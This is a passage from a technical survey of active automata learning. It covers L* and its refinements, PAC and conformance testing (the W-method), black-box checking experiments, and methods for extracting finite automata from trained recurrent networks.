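L* can add 1,000 prefixes to the upper part after a counterexample of 1,000 symbols, even if that counterexample reveals only one new state. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to find that state with a binary search. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* build this search into L* as follows.

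The learner keeps exactly one prefix for each state of its hypothesis. Given a counterexample w, it can replace the first i symbols of w with the prefix for the state the hypothesis reaches after reading them, then query whether the target accepts the resulting string. When i = 0, the string is still w, so the answer is the target's classification of w. When i is the full length of w, the string is just the prefix for the state the hypothesis reaches after w, and the answer matches the hypothesis's classification of w, which is wrong. The answer must therefore change at some point as i goes from 0 to the length of w.

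Suppose the hypothesis is the one-state automaton that accepts everything, and the teacher returns abba as a counterexample to it for "no bb". The only state has the prefix ε, so each replacement simply deletes symbols from the front:

| Symbols replaced | Remaining string | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | abba | reject |
| 1 | bba | reject |
| 2 | ba | accept |
| 3 | a | accept |
| 4 | ε | accept |

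A binary search needs only two of these verdicts. It tries ba in the middle and then bba, and finds that the target accepts ba but rejects bba. The suffix ba therefore distinguishes b from ε, which the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The learner adds b as a new state and ba as a new suffix. It then closes the table, which adds the state bb and completes the automaton.

Altogether, this takes 12 membership queries, while the original L* needs 17 with the same counterexample. The difference grows with the length of the counterexample. The new bound is

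(k + 1)n² + n log₂ m,

so m affects the number of queries only through its logarithm. For twenty states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this gives about 1,400 queries. The bound for the original L* is about 760,000.

If an improved hypothesis still misclassifies the same counterexample, the learner can search it again. In one of the notes' examples, the target accepts strings whose number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and the learner uses the counterexample bbb twice.

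Rivest and Schapire also dealt with machines that cannot be reset between queries. Their learner uses a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs identify the state the machine has reached, so the learner can continue from there instead of returning to the start.

### Discrimination trees, TTT and L#

Even with binary search, a table has a cell for every combination of prefix and suffix, and many of these cells are unnecessary. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's 1994 textbook replaces the table with a discrimination tree, in which each inner node contains a suffix and each leaf is a state. To find the state of a new prefix, the learner starts at the root, adds the root's suffix to the prefix, asks for the verdict on the resulting string, and takes the branch for that verdict. It does the same at each node until it reaches a leaf.

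For "no bb", the root contains ε. Its "reject" branch leads to the dead state, and its "accept" branch leads to a node with the suffix b, which separates start from after-b. A single query places bba or bbb in the dead state, so the learner doesn't need to query bbab or bbbb. Placing a prefix in a tree with 1,000 leaves takes about ten queries if the tree is well balanced, but can take 999 in the worst case, when the tree is one long chain.

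Long counterexamples cause a further problem. The suffixes found by binary search are pieces of a counterexample, and a long suffix lengthens every later query that uses it. The TTT algorithm, which Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen published in 2014, replaces such suffixes with shorter ones. In the example above, the suffix ba separates start from after-b. But the symbol b leads from start to after-b and from after-b to dead, and ε already separates after-b from dead. So b followed by ε, which is just b, also separates start from after-b and can replace ba. Every suffix that TTT finally keeps, apart from ε, has this form of one symbol followed by a suffix already in the tree.

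L#, published by Frits Vaandrager and colleagues in 2022, needs neither a table nor a discrimination tree. It stores all observations in a prefix tree, as passive algorithms do. Two prefixes are "apart" if the tree contains a suffix after which their outputs differ. L# keeps a set of prefixes that are all apart from one another, called the basis, and tries to match each one-symbol extension of the basis to one of its members:

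1. If an extension is apart from every member of the basis, it joins the basis as a new state.
2. If it could still match two members, L# takes a suffix that separates those two and asks for the result of that suffix after the extension. The answer rules out at least one of them.
3. When every extension has exactly one possible match, L# has a candidate automaton. It proposes this automaton once it agrees with everything in the tree.

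In L#, the basis and its extensions play the roles of RPNI's red and blue states. Where RPNI has to guess whether two states are the same, L# can make another query. In the worst case, it makes the same order of queries as the best earlier algorithms, and Vaandrager and colleagues found it competitive with them in experiments.

### A comparison with passive learning and gradient descent

In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) compared L*, RPNI and gradient descent on the same targets. They took specifications from SYNTCOMP, a competition for software that constructs controllers automatically, and built a finite-state machine from each to use as a target. The targets include lifts, kitchen timers and arbiters that share a resource between users.

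The networks were state-space models, a kind of recurrent network with a linear update:

h(t + 1) = A h(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C h(t).

Here u is a vector that encodes the input, h is the state and y is the output, which the program rounds to yes-or-no values. Training sets the matrices A, B and C. Each network trained on 9,000 random traces of 20 steps, for up to 1,000 passes through the data. RPNI received between 5,000 and 30,000 such traces. L* ran its membership queries on the target machine, and random walks through the machine replaced equivalence queries.

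L* reproduced 77.3% of the targets perfectly, compared with 56.0% for RPNI and 33.3% for the state-space models. The table gives results for four of the targets. Accuracy is the percentage of 20-step traces with no wrong outputs.

| Target | L*: accuracy, queries | RPNI: accuracy, traces | State-space model: accuracy, traces processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter | 100%, 888 | 100%, 5,000 | 100%, 1.8 million |
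| KitchenTimerV3 | 100%, 11,775 | 93.5%, 30,000 | 1.1%, 8.1 million |
| storage-GF-64 | 96.3%, 1,053,092 | 82.2%, 20,000 | 92.3%, 8.1 million |
| chain-simple-50 | no result | 64.7%, 5,000 | 94.2%, 8.1 million |

Fishell and colleagues conclude that state-space models need orders of magnitude more data than the symbolic methods. Their figures overstate the gap because they count a trace again each time training reuses it. No network trained on more than 9,000 different traces, which is about ten times the number of queries L* needed for the arbiter and fewer than it needed for KitchenTimerV3. RPNI may also need fewer traces than reported, since the smallest sample tested was 5,000. The success rates are more informative than the data counts, but they probably understate how well L* can do. Most of its complete failures have no query count, which suggests that those runs reached their time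 limit.

The design of the networks may also explain some of their failures. A model that follows the equations above can't compute "no bb", whatever its training data. Its score for a string, before rounding, is a sum of terms, each depending on one input symbol and its distance from the end of the string. Together, baba and abab have one a and one b in each position, and so do bbaa and aabb. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the model can't put both baba and abab above the threshold and both bbaa and aabb below it. Widely used state-space models such as Mamba are more complex, and the experiment didn't test them.

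Fishell and colleagues also looked for the target's states inside a network that had learned its target perfectly. They projected the network's state vectors onto two dimensions and found that vectors for different target states overlapped. When they clustered the projected vectors, the clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.41 with the true states, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected by chance. They take this as evidence that gradient descent doesn't recover the automaton's structure. The evidence is limited because states that overlap in two dimensions may be well separated in the full space.

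In a further experiment, they used the automaton as a starting point for training. They proved that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly, provided that its input at each step encodes the machine's current state as well as the input symbol. They then changed the arbiters so that each also had to keep every user's share of grants close to the average, which no finite automaton can do because it takes unbounded memory. Networks initialised from the original arbiter reached 90% accuracy on the new task an average of 243 passes earlier than randomly initialised networks.

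On a few targets, L* stopped with an automaton that was only about 95% to 99% accurate, probably because the random walks had failed to find a counterexample. This couldn't have happened with a perfect teacher.

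## Who answers the equivalence query when the target is a black box?

Running a black box answers membership queries but not equivalence queries, because by Moore's theorem no finite set of tests can confirm a hypothesis without a bound on the number of states. People who use L* in practice therefore replace the equivalence query with a round of tests. They compare the hypothesis with the black box on many strings, either drawn at random or constructed from the hypothesis. They give the learner any string on which the two differ, and stop when a whole round finds no difference.

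### Testing on random strings

In 1988, Angluin worked out how many random strings are enough for PAC learning. As before, ε is the tolerable error on strings drawn from a distribution D, and δ is the tolerable risk of exceeding it.

Suppose a hypothesis has an error of at least ε. One random string fails to expose it with probability at most 1 − ε, so q independent strings all fail to expose it with probability at most

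(1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq).

With q = (1/ε) ln(1/δ), the right-hand side is δ. That would do for a single hypothesis, but L* may propose many, and each gives a bad automaton another chance to pass. Nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Angluin therefore allows the i-th hypothesis only a share δ/2ⁱ of the risk. Solving e^(−εq) = δ/2ⁱ for q gives the number of tests for that hypothesis:

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

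The shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to δ, so the probability that L* stops at a hypothesis with an error of ε or more is at most δ, however many hypotheses it needs.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis has to pass 369 tests and the tenth 993. For a target with twenty states, L* proposes at most twenty hypotheses, which need fewer than 20,600 tests altogether. Increasing confidence by lowering δ to 0.001 adds only about 391 tests per hypothesis, but increasing accuracy by lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies all these test counts by ten.

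Together with membership queries, these tests make L* an efficient PAC learner for DFAs. Random examples alone don't allow this if RSA is secure.

The calculation uses only the target's verdicts, so it applies to any kind of network. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use it to replace an equivalence test that searched the hidden states of recurrent networks. This lets them apply their learner to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the target is not regular, there is no limit on the number of hypotheses, but the same guarantee holds if the learner stops.

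### What random tests miss

The guarantee limits how often the hypothesis and the target disagree, but a very rare disagreement may be the only one that matters. Consider a lock automaton that accepts one secret string of 40 bits. L*'s first hypothesis rejects every string. If D makes all strings of 40 bits equally likely, the chance that one of 369 tests hits the secret string is about one in three billion, so L* will almost certainly stop with this one-state automaton. Its error is about 10⁻¹², far below the permitted 0.01, but it is wrong about the only string that the lock accepts.

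Angluin uses nearly the same example to show how much easier PAC learning is than exact learning. Finding the secret string exactly can take exponentially many queries if every guess must be a single string, but PAC learning needs only a number of random examples that grows linearly with the string's length. If the secret string is among them, the learner returns it. Otherwise, the learner may return any string it hasn't seen, and the task is easier because this answer can count as a success even when it is wrong.

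Strings that D never produces do not affect the error. The 2,001-state machine mentioned earlier differs from "no bb" only on strings of more than a thousand symbols. If D never produces strings that long, the three-state "no bb" automaton has zero error for this machine, and no number of tests drawn from D will reveal the difference.

### Why fidelity depends on the test distribution

When the target is a network, the error in Angluin's calculation is one minus the fidelity. If a hypothesis passes her tests, we can therefore claim, for example, that its fidelity is above 99%, with 95% confidence. This claim means little unless we also specify D, the distribution from which the test strings are drawn.

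Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings without "bb", and someone extracts the automaton for "at most one b" from it. The fidelity of this automaton on strings of 30 symbols varies enormously:

| Test strings of length 30 | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| all strings, equally likely | 99.8% |
| half with "bb", half without | 50.0% |
| only strings without "bb" | 0.001% |

If all strings are equally likely, this automaton passes a round of 369 tests nearly half the time. That is consistent with the guarantee because the automaton's error is below 1%, even though it is wrong about almost every string that the network accepts.

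An error bound carries over to a new distribution in a weaker form. If the new distribution makes no string more than c times as likely as the old one did, the error can be at most c times as large. Between the first and last rows of the table, c is about 493, so a 1% bound for the first row does not limit the error in the last.

Da Silva and Yovine show how much a learner can miss by never testing some kinds of input. They study networks trained on balanced brackets and learn tree automata instead of DFAs. Tree automata read trees rather than strings, so they can follow nesting. An earlier algorithm labels every unbalanced string "reject" without querying the network. For one transformer, this gave a tree automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine used the network's outputs on unbalanced strings instead, the automaton had up to 53 states, because the network accepts some of those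 strings. Yet the grammars built from the two automata agreed on every balanced string in a random sample, so a test on balanced strings alone would have given both the same fidelity.

The queries made during learning also can't replace a random sample. As da Silva and Yovine point out, a single unbalanced string that the network accepts refutes the assumption that it accepts only balanced ones. But the proportion of such strings among the queries doesn't give a PAC bound on how often the network accepts unbalanced strings, because the strings queried depended on the course of the learning. Estimating fidelity requires strings drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

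### Conformance testing and the W-method

Conformance testing builds the test strings from the hypothesis. The classic construction is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a version for DFAs in which every test string has three parts:

1. an access string, which leads to one of the hypothesis's states (the set has one for each state, including ε for the start state);
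2. any string of at most k + 1 symbols;
3. a suffix from a characterization set, which contains ε and separates every two states of the hypothesis.

If the black box has at most k more states than the hypothesis and agrees with it on all these strings, the two accept the same language. A test set with this property is called k-complete.

For "no bb", we can use the access strings ε, b and bb and the suffixes ε and b. With k = 0, the 18 combinations give only eleven different strings. These are the same eleven that L* queried to build the hypothesis, so testing them again adds no information. This agrees with Angluin's theorem that any DFA that fits the table but accepts a different language has more states than the hypothesis.

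With k = 1 there are 23 strings, and the new ones can expose a mistake. The minimal DFA for "does not begin with bb" has four states. It agrees with "no bb" on the first eleven strings, but it accepts the new string abb, which "no bb" excludes.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) divides the proof that the W-method works into two steps. The first shows that the tests reach every state of the black box. Suppose the hypothesis is minimal and has n states, and the black box has at most n + k. The n access strings must lead to n different states of the black box, because the suffixes separate them. That leaves at most k other states. A shortest path from the first n states to any of the others stays among those others after its first symbol, so it has at most k symbols. Every state of the black box is therefore at most k symbols beyond some access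 string.

The second step uses the remaining symbol of the middle part to check the transitions. Let u be an access string followed by at most k symbols, and let x be one more symbol. By the first step, some string v of the same form as u leads the black box to the same state as ux. The tests compare the hypothesis with the black box after both ux and v, using every suffix in the characterization set. Since the black box gives the same verdicts after ux as after v, so does the hypothesis. The suffixes separate all the states of the hypothesis, so ux and v must lead it to the same state. Each state of the black box therefore corresponds to a single state of the hypothesis, with the same verdict and matching transitions, so the two machines accept the same strings.

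### The cost of extra states

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states, k, as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet. For "no bb", there are 3 × 2^(k+2) − 1 strings, or 12,287 for ten extra states and about 12.6 million for twenty. With an alphabet of 200 symbols, there are eight million possible middle parts for k = 2 and 1.6 billion for k = 3.

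The 40-bit lock has 42 states, 41 more than the hypothesis that rejects everything. The W-method would find the secret string, but only by testing all 8.8 trillion strings of up to 42 bits. A method that uses fewer tests would still need a number that grows exponentially with the length of the secret string, because a test set that omits any 40-bit string would miss the lock that accepts it.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) shows that the guarantee also covers machines with more than k extra states, as long as every state is at most k symbols beyond one of the access strings. For "no bb" and k = 2, this includes some machines with as many as 15 states, whereas the usual statement covers only machines with up to five. The tests can still miss a difference that appears only after a long sequence of inputs.

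Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by using fewer symbols in the middle part. In one example, a coffee machine has four inputs: coffee, espresso, tea and a one-euro coin. Espresso and tea never change the state in the current hypothesis. With k = 2, the W-method needs 112 tests. Leaving those two inputs out of the middle part reduces this to 12, which still include a counterexample. The smaller set is complete only if the omitted inputs really are irrelevant, which nobody can check from outside. Kruger and colleagues therefore combine several restricted sets and draw tests more often from those that have already produced counterexamples. This helped little on small and medium-sized models, but it made it possible to learn some large industrial models that could not be learned before.

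When a complete set is too large to run, tools such as LearnLib sample strings from it. Angluin's calculation still applies if the samples for each hypothesis are independent, but the error is then measured on strings built around that hypothesis. These samples may find mistakes better than uniform ones do, but they are a poor basis for comparing the fidelity of two automata, because each automaton has its own test distribution.

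The W-method's assumption is hard to justify for a trained network. An engineer may have some idea how many states a protocol needs, but there is no useful limit on the number of states in a recurrent network with a vector of 400 real numbers. If the network passes the tests for k = 2, the tester knows only that the automaton is exactly right or the network has at least three more states than the automaton.

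### Black-box checking

Someone who wants to know whether a program can ever send a response before it receives a request may not need a complete model of the program. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking*, proposed a way to test such a property while the learner is still at work. They combined L* and conformance testing with model checking, which determines whether a known automaton can violate a given property. For properties that a finite run can violate, each new hypothesis goes through these steps:

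1. A model checker searches for a string on which the hypothesis violates the property.
2. If it finds one, the tester runs the black box on that string. If the black box also violates the property, the search is over. If not, the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* uses it to build the next one.
3. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, the tester compares it with the black box by the W-method, first for k = 0 and then for larger k, up to the assumed maximum number of states. Any difference goes to L* as a counterexample. If there is none, the method concludes that the property holds.

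Suppose the black box accepts exactly the strings that don't contain "bb", and the property to check is that it never accepts a string containing "bb". L*'s first hypothesis accepts everything, so the model checker can return bb as a violation. The black box rejects bb, so bb is a counterexample to the hypothesis. The perfect teacher gave the same counterexample in the earlier run of L*, but here it took a single query to the black box. The next hypothesis has the right three states and satisfies the property, and the W-method begins only then.

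Any violation that the method reports is real, because the black box itself has shown it, even if the hypothesis is badly wrong about other strings. The conclusion that a property holds is only as reliable as the assumed maximum number of states. It is also much more expensive to reach. Let the black box have l states and p input symbols, and let n be the assumed maximum. The time to find an existing violation is exponential only in l, while confirming that there is none takes additional time of the order

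l³ × p^(n−l+1).

Without a maximum, the tester can continue for as long as time permits. Peled and colleagues regard locks as pathological and prove that, for almost all random machines, a test of polynomial length finds a violation if one exists.

### The 2025 evaluation

Most later users of these techniques ran the model checker only on the final hypothesis. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured the benefit of Peled and colleagues' proposal to check every hypothesis. They used 77 models of real systems, including Bluetooth devices, implementations of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and industrial controllers from ASML. They used L# as the learner and ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

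Where L# could learn the full model, black-box checking, which checks every hypothesis, found violations with 3.4% of the queries the usual approach needed. Most of the saving came from the tests that replace equivalence queries. It needed 1.9% as many of those tests, and 27.2% as many of the queries L# uses to build its hypotheses.

The method also worked when it could not learn the full model. On thirty controllers from a 2019 verification competition, it found 94% of the violations. One of these controllers has 3,966 states and violates five of the 17 properties that Pellen and colleagues checked. Hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to find all five violations.

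On a smaller set of 27 violated properties, Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a tester that chose its inputs from the specification and didn't learn a model. Black-box checking found all 27 violations with every seed. The other tester found 19 with at least one seed and only seven with every seed, although it was allowed ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. Each of its tests had at most twice as many steps as the specification had states, which may have been too short to expose some violations. Pellen and colleagues suspect that the W-method would also have missed many, because some of their systems have around 200 inputs, which makes k = 2 the practical limit.

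All the systems were simulations of models that earlier researchers had obtained by automata learning, so the sample probably favours systems that are easy to learn. The simulations also understated how much testing the usual approach needs. In most experiments, the learner stopped as soon as its hypothesis was correct, but only someone who already has the true model can know when that happens. With a real system, the tester would have to run a last round of tests that finds nothing. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study, reports that learning a model of a real SSH implementation took two days, about half of it spent testing the final hypothesis. It puts the proportion of queries at 3% and the share of violations found in the competition's controllers at 96%.

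## How are automata extracted from recurrent networks?

The earliest extraction methods needed access to the network's state vectors and didn't use queries. In 1989, Axel Cleeremans and colleagues showed that the state vectors of an Elman network trained on a regular language form groups that resemble the states of a DFA. Researchers then looked for ways to turn such groups into an automaton. Some later methods combine the state vectors with L*, while others use only the network's accept-or-reject outputs.

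### Cutting the state space into cells

In 1996, Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles published a method that divides the space of state vectors into cells and treats each cell as one state. As Weiss and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each number in the state vector into q equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. Start with the network's initial vector and the cell that contains it. Run the network for one step on each symbol and note which cell the new vector falls into. This gives the cell's transitions.
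3. Do the same for every new cell, using the first vector that reached it. If a symbol leads to a cell that already has a vector, go no further along that path.
4. Make a cell accepting if the network accepts its first vector.

A single state vector therefore determines whether its whole cell accepts or rejects, and where all the cell's transitions lead. Omlin and Giles justified this by assuming that the network is continuous, so that a small change in one state makes only a small change in the next.

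The one-number machine for "no bb" from the opening section has a state h that starts at 0. Reading a changes h to h/4, reading b changes it to h/4 + 3/4, and the machine rejects for good once h reaches 15/16. With q = 2, the initial value 0 is in the lower cell. The string b leads to 0.75, which the machine accepts, and bb leads to 0.9375, which it rejects, but both values are in the upper cell. Because 0.75 is the first value to reach the upper cell, both cells are accepting and the extracted automaton accepts every string.

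With q = 8, each cell is 0.125 wide, and 0.75 and 0.9375 fall into different cells. The method now finds four states, because ba leads to 0.1875, which is in a different cell from 0. The cells containing 0 and 0.1875 have the same verdict and transitions, so minimising the automaton merges them and gives the correct three states.

This works for one number, but a vector of d numbers has qᵈ cells. Omlin and Giles's networks used vectors of eight numbers, which have 256 cells for q = 2 and about 17 million for q = 8. A vector of 50 numbers has more than 10¹⁵ cells even for q = 2. The method creates states only for cells that the network reaches, but it can still reach tens of thousands, as the experiments below show. The method also divides every dimension equally finely, including those that do not affect the verdict.

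### Clustering the state vectors

Other researchers run the network on a sample of strings, collect the state vectors that occur, and group them with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which chooses k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each cluster becomes a state, so the automaton has at most k states however long the vectors are. A cluster's transitions can come from a single vector, as in Omlin and Giles's method, or from the most common transition among all its vectors for each input symbol.

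The user has to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. If k is too small, a cluster may mix vectors that need different states, and the method does not detect this. Users usually try several values of k and keep the automaton that agrees best with the network on a test set. Dividing the space into cells has the same weakness, because the user also has to choose q in advance.

### The network as a teacher for L*

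Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav divide the state space during the extraction instead, and only where they find a reason to. Their paper *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, which they presented in 2018 and extended in 2022, makes the network the teacher for L*. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. For an equivalence query, the program compares L*'s hypothesis with a second automaton, which it builds from a coarse partition of the state space by Omlin and Giles's procedure. Either automaton may be wrong, so the network settles every disagreement:

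1. The program follows strings through the network and the hypothesis together. For each string, it records the network's state vector, the cell that contains this vector, and the state of the hypothesis.
2. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a string, that string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
3. Two strings u and v may lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. L*'s hypotheses are minimal, so some suffix s distinguishes these two states. The program runs the network on us and vs. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample.
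4. If the hypothesis is right about both, the network also treats u and v differently, so they don't belong in the same cell. The program splits the cell and compares the two automata again.
5. If the comparison finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the hypothesis.

To split a cell, the program trains a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the vectors on both sides. Each split adds only one cell, so the number of cells depends on the number of conflicts and not on the length of the vectors. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use the same framework but divide the state space with flat boundaries, called hyperplanes, whereas Weiss and colleagues' boundaries can be curved.

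Suppose the network is the one-number machine for "no bb" and L* has proposed the correct three-state DFA. The partition begins with a single cell.

| Cells | First conflict | Network's verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | ε and b share a cell, but lead to start and after-b | accepts b, rejects bb | split between 0 and 0.75 |
| two | b and bb share a cell, but lead to after-b and dead | accepts b, rejects bb | split between 0.75 and 0.9375 |
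| three | none | | accept the hypothesis |

In the first line, the distinguishing suffix is b, so the program tests b and bb. In the second line, the suffix is ε, so the program tests the same two strings again. The hypothesis classifies both correctly each time, so the partition must change.

If the hypothesis were instead the DFA for "at most one b", the same three cells would reveal the mistake. The strings ε and ba lead to the same cell but to different states of this DFA, because ba already contains a b. The suffix b distinguishes those states, so the program runs the network on b and bab. The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects bab, which becomes the counterexample.

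### Agreement does not prove equivalence

The comparison can also end too early. L*'s first hypothesis for "no bb" accepts every string, and the partition still has only one cell at that point. The program checks ε, a and b. The network accepts all three, and they all lead to the same cell and the same state. The program therefore finds no conflict between the hypothesis and the partition and stops, even though the network rejects bb.

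Weiss and colleagues warn that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network. They do guarantee that every counterexample is real, because the network has classified it. If the network's language is regular, the properties of L* ensure that the extracted automaton never has more states than the minimal DFA for that language, though it can have fewer.

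They take two precautions against stopping early. First, they give the program extra strings to check before it accepts a hypothesis, either one accepted and one rejected string or 100 short random ones. In the example, supplying bb would be enough. Second, they make the first split much larger than the later ones by cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which creates up to 1,024 cells.

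Much of the method's success depends on these precautions, which are rules of thumb with no guarantee. When Weiss and colleagues removed the random strings and reduced the first split to a single dimension, the automata extracted from networks trained on five-state targets averaged only about two states. Their fidelity was between 63% and 75%, compared with 99% or more with the precautions.

### Cells, clusters and queries compared

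Weiss and colleagues compared the three approaches on the same 180 networks. They generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and trained six networks on each. Half of the networks were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and half were gated recurrent units (GRUs), two widely used designs that learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. The networks had state sizes of 50, 100 or 500.

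L* had a limit of 30 seconds per network, after which it returned its latest hypothesis. The cell method used q = 2 and had a limit of 500 seconds. For k-means, seven values of k up to 31 were tried, and the automaton that agreed best with the network on its test set was kept. The table gives averages for networks of state size 100, with fidelity measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Some automata built from cells were incomplete, so for these the table shows coverage, the percentage of strings for which the automaton had every transition it needed.

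| Network | Target: states, symbols | L*: states, fidelity | k-means: states, fidelity | Cells: states, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5, 3 | 5.0, 100% | 3.9, 81% | 40,088, 100% |
| LSTM | 5, 5 | 6.6, 100% | 4.3, 82% | 47,873, 79% |
| LSTM | 10, 3 | 23.4, 99% | 12.0, 74% | 83,402, 2% |
| GRU | 5, 3 | 5.0, 100% | 4.9, 100% | 49,203, 100% |
| GRU | 5, 5 | 5.0, 100% | 5.0, 100% | 60,089, 41% |
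| GRU | 10, 3 | 23.3, 100% | 10.5, 94% | 103,488, 6% |

For the five-state targets, the cell method produced between about 16,900 and 82,900 states on average across all state sizes, while L* produced between 5 and 20. For state size 500, many of the automata built from cells covered almost no strings of 50 symbols or more. On the strings they did cover, they nearly always agreed with the network. The cells may capture the network's states well, or, as Weiss and colleagues point out, there may have been so many cells that each vector had one to itself.

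Clustering did almost as well as L* on the GRUs but much worse on the LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues do not explain the difference. It might arise because k-means groups vectors by distance and an LSTM's state includes memory values with no upper limit, so a few large values could outweigh the dimensions that matter. These experiments did not test that explanation.

L* was also the fastest of the three in most cases. It took about four seconds for the LSTMs in the first row, while k-means took 70, most of it spent clustering the same vectors with different values of k. But the comparison favours methods that look for small automata, because nearly all these networks had learned a language with a small DFA.

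### Strings that networks with perfect scores get wrong

In two other experiments, the networks had learned something different from what their training data suggested. In the first, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere in the string. Both networks correctly classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings. No DFA can recognise this language, but for any fixed limit on nesting depth, a DFA can recognise the balanced strings that stay within it.

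L* produced a series of such automata. For the GRU, the first counterexamples were "))", "(())" and "((()))", and each later one added a level of nesting until the automaton could handle eight levels. Then the program found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. After L* took this string into account, its next automaton was larger and no longer described balanced brackets to any depth. The training data contained brackets nested up to eleven levels deep, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of the deeply nested examples.

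In the second experiment, they trained an LSTM on simple email addresses. A valid address began with a letter, contained an @ sign, and ended in .com, .net or .co.xy, where x and y could be any two letters. The network was right about all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within 22 seconds of search time, the program had found three errors:

| String | Network | Correct verdict |
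|---|---|---|
| 25.net | accept | reject |
| 5x.nem | accept | reject |
| 2hs.net | accept | reject |

None of these strings contains an @ sign. A user who saw only the perfect test score would have no reason to suspect that the network sometimes ignores such an obvious requirement.

The extracted automaton was useless in this case. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states that classified the training strings hardly better than chance, and it did not complete another hypothesis before the 400-second limit. Even with up to 100 clusters, k-means clustering returned an automaton that rejected every string. The counterexamples were still informative, because each one shows something about the network that anyone can check by running it.

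In the email experiment, the network correctly classified some counterexamples, such as @@y.net, that the hypothesis got wrong. Finding the network's errors therefore also requires knowing the correct classifications. Weiss and colleagues report that many networks with perfect scores on large test sets still misclassified some simple strings.

### Extraction from verdicts alone

The methods described so far all need the network's state vectors. In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine published a version of L* that needs only the network's accept or reject output for each string. It answers equivalence queries by testing random strings, and they gave it a PAC-learning analysis similar to Angluin's sampling bound.

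Weiss and colleagues compared random sampling with their own method. On networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, sampling recovered every language using up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query. It took about ten seconds per network, while their method took less than one. Sampling also succeeded for many of the networks trained on random DFAs. For three of the Tomita grammars, their own method got its first counterexample from the random strings it checks as a precaution.

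Balanced brackets were much harder for random sampling. Both methods had 400 seconds, and fidelity is for the training strings:

| Network | State vectors: depth, fidelity | Random strings: depth, fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8, 99.98% | 2, 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8, 99.98% | 3, 94.19% |

Among random strings of ten symbols over this 28-symbol alphabet, about one in 4,500 is balanced with brackets at least two levels deep, and only about one in three million is balanced with at least three levels. An automaton that handles only one level therefore agrees with the correct language on more than 99.9% of these random strings, and would pass a round of 369 random tests more than nine times in ten.

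A tester who sees only the network's verdicts can still choose better strings than random ones. The W-method, described in the previous section, builds its tests from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis handles one level of nesting, the access string "(", the middle part "()" and the suffix ")" form "(())". A complete test set for one extra state includes this string and has at most 4,878 strings. If the hypothesis handles two levels, the set includes "((()))" and has at most 9,756 strings. The number of tests grows slowly with depth, while the chance of finding a deeper string at random falls several hundredfold with each level.

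In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues extracted automata using only the network's inputs and outputs. They combined active learning with conformance tests guided by the current hypothesis. In several experiments, these tests found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced. Some of the counterexamples revealed generalisations by the network that the other methods had missed.

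Access to the state vectors therefore does not guarantee a better automaton. The partition used by Weiss and colleagues may be too coarse in the region where the network behaves unexpectedly, in which case the comparison ends without finding that behaviour. Conformance tests can still find it if it begins within a few symbols of a state already in the hypothesis, but they will miss it if it begins much later. The two searches fail in different ways, and a user who has the state vectors can run both.

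### How a network's errors enlarge the automaton

L* treats every answer from the network as final. Suppose a network accepts the strings that don't contain "bb", but wrongly rejects one of them, which is 20 symbols long. The minimal DFA for its language then has 24 states instead of three, because each of that string's 21 prefixes needs its own state. The 24-state DFA is the correct result, since it describes what the network does, but a reader would learn more from the three-state automaton and a note about the exception.

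Researchers often call such errors noise, but unlike random noise, they can't be corrected by repeating a query and taking the majority answer, because a trained network classifies the same string the same way each time. The state-merging programs described earlier can tolerate some noise because they may merge two states despite a few conflicting labels. In standard L*, however, a single answer is enough to separate two prefixes, and later evidence can't undo the separation.

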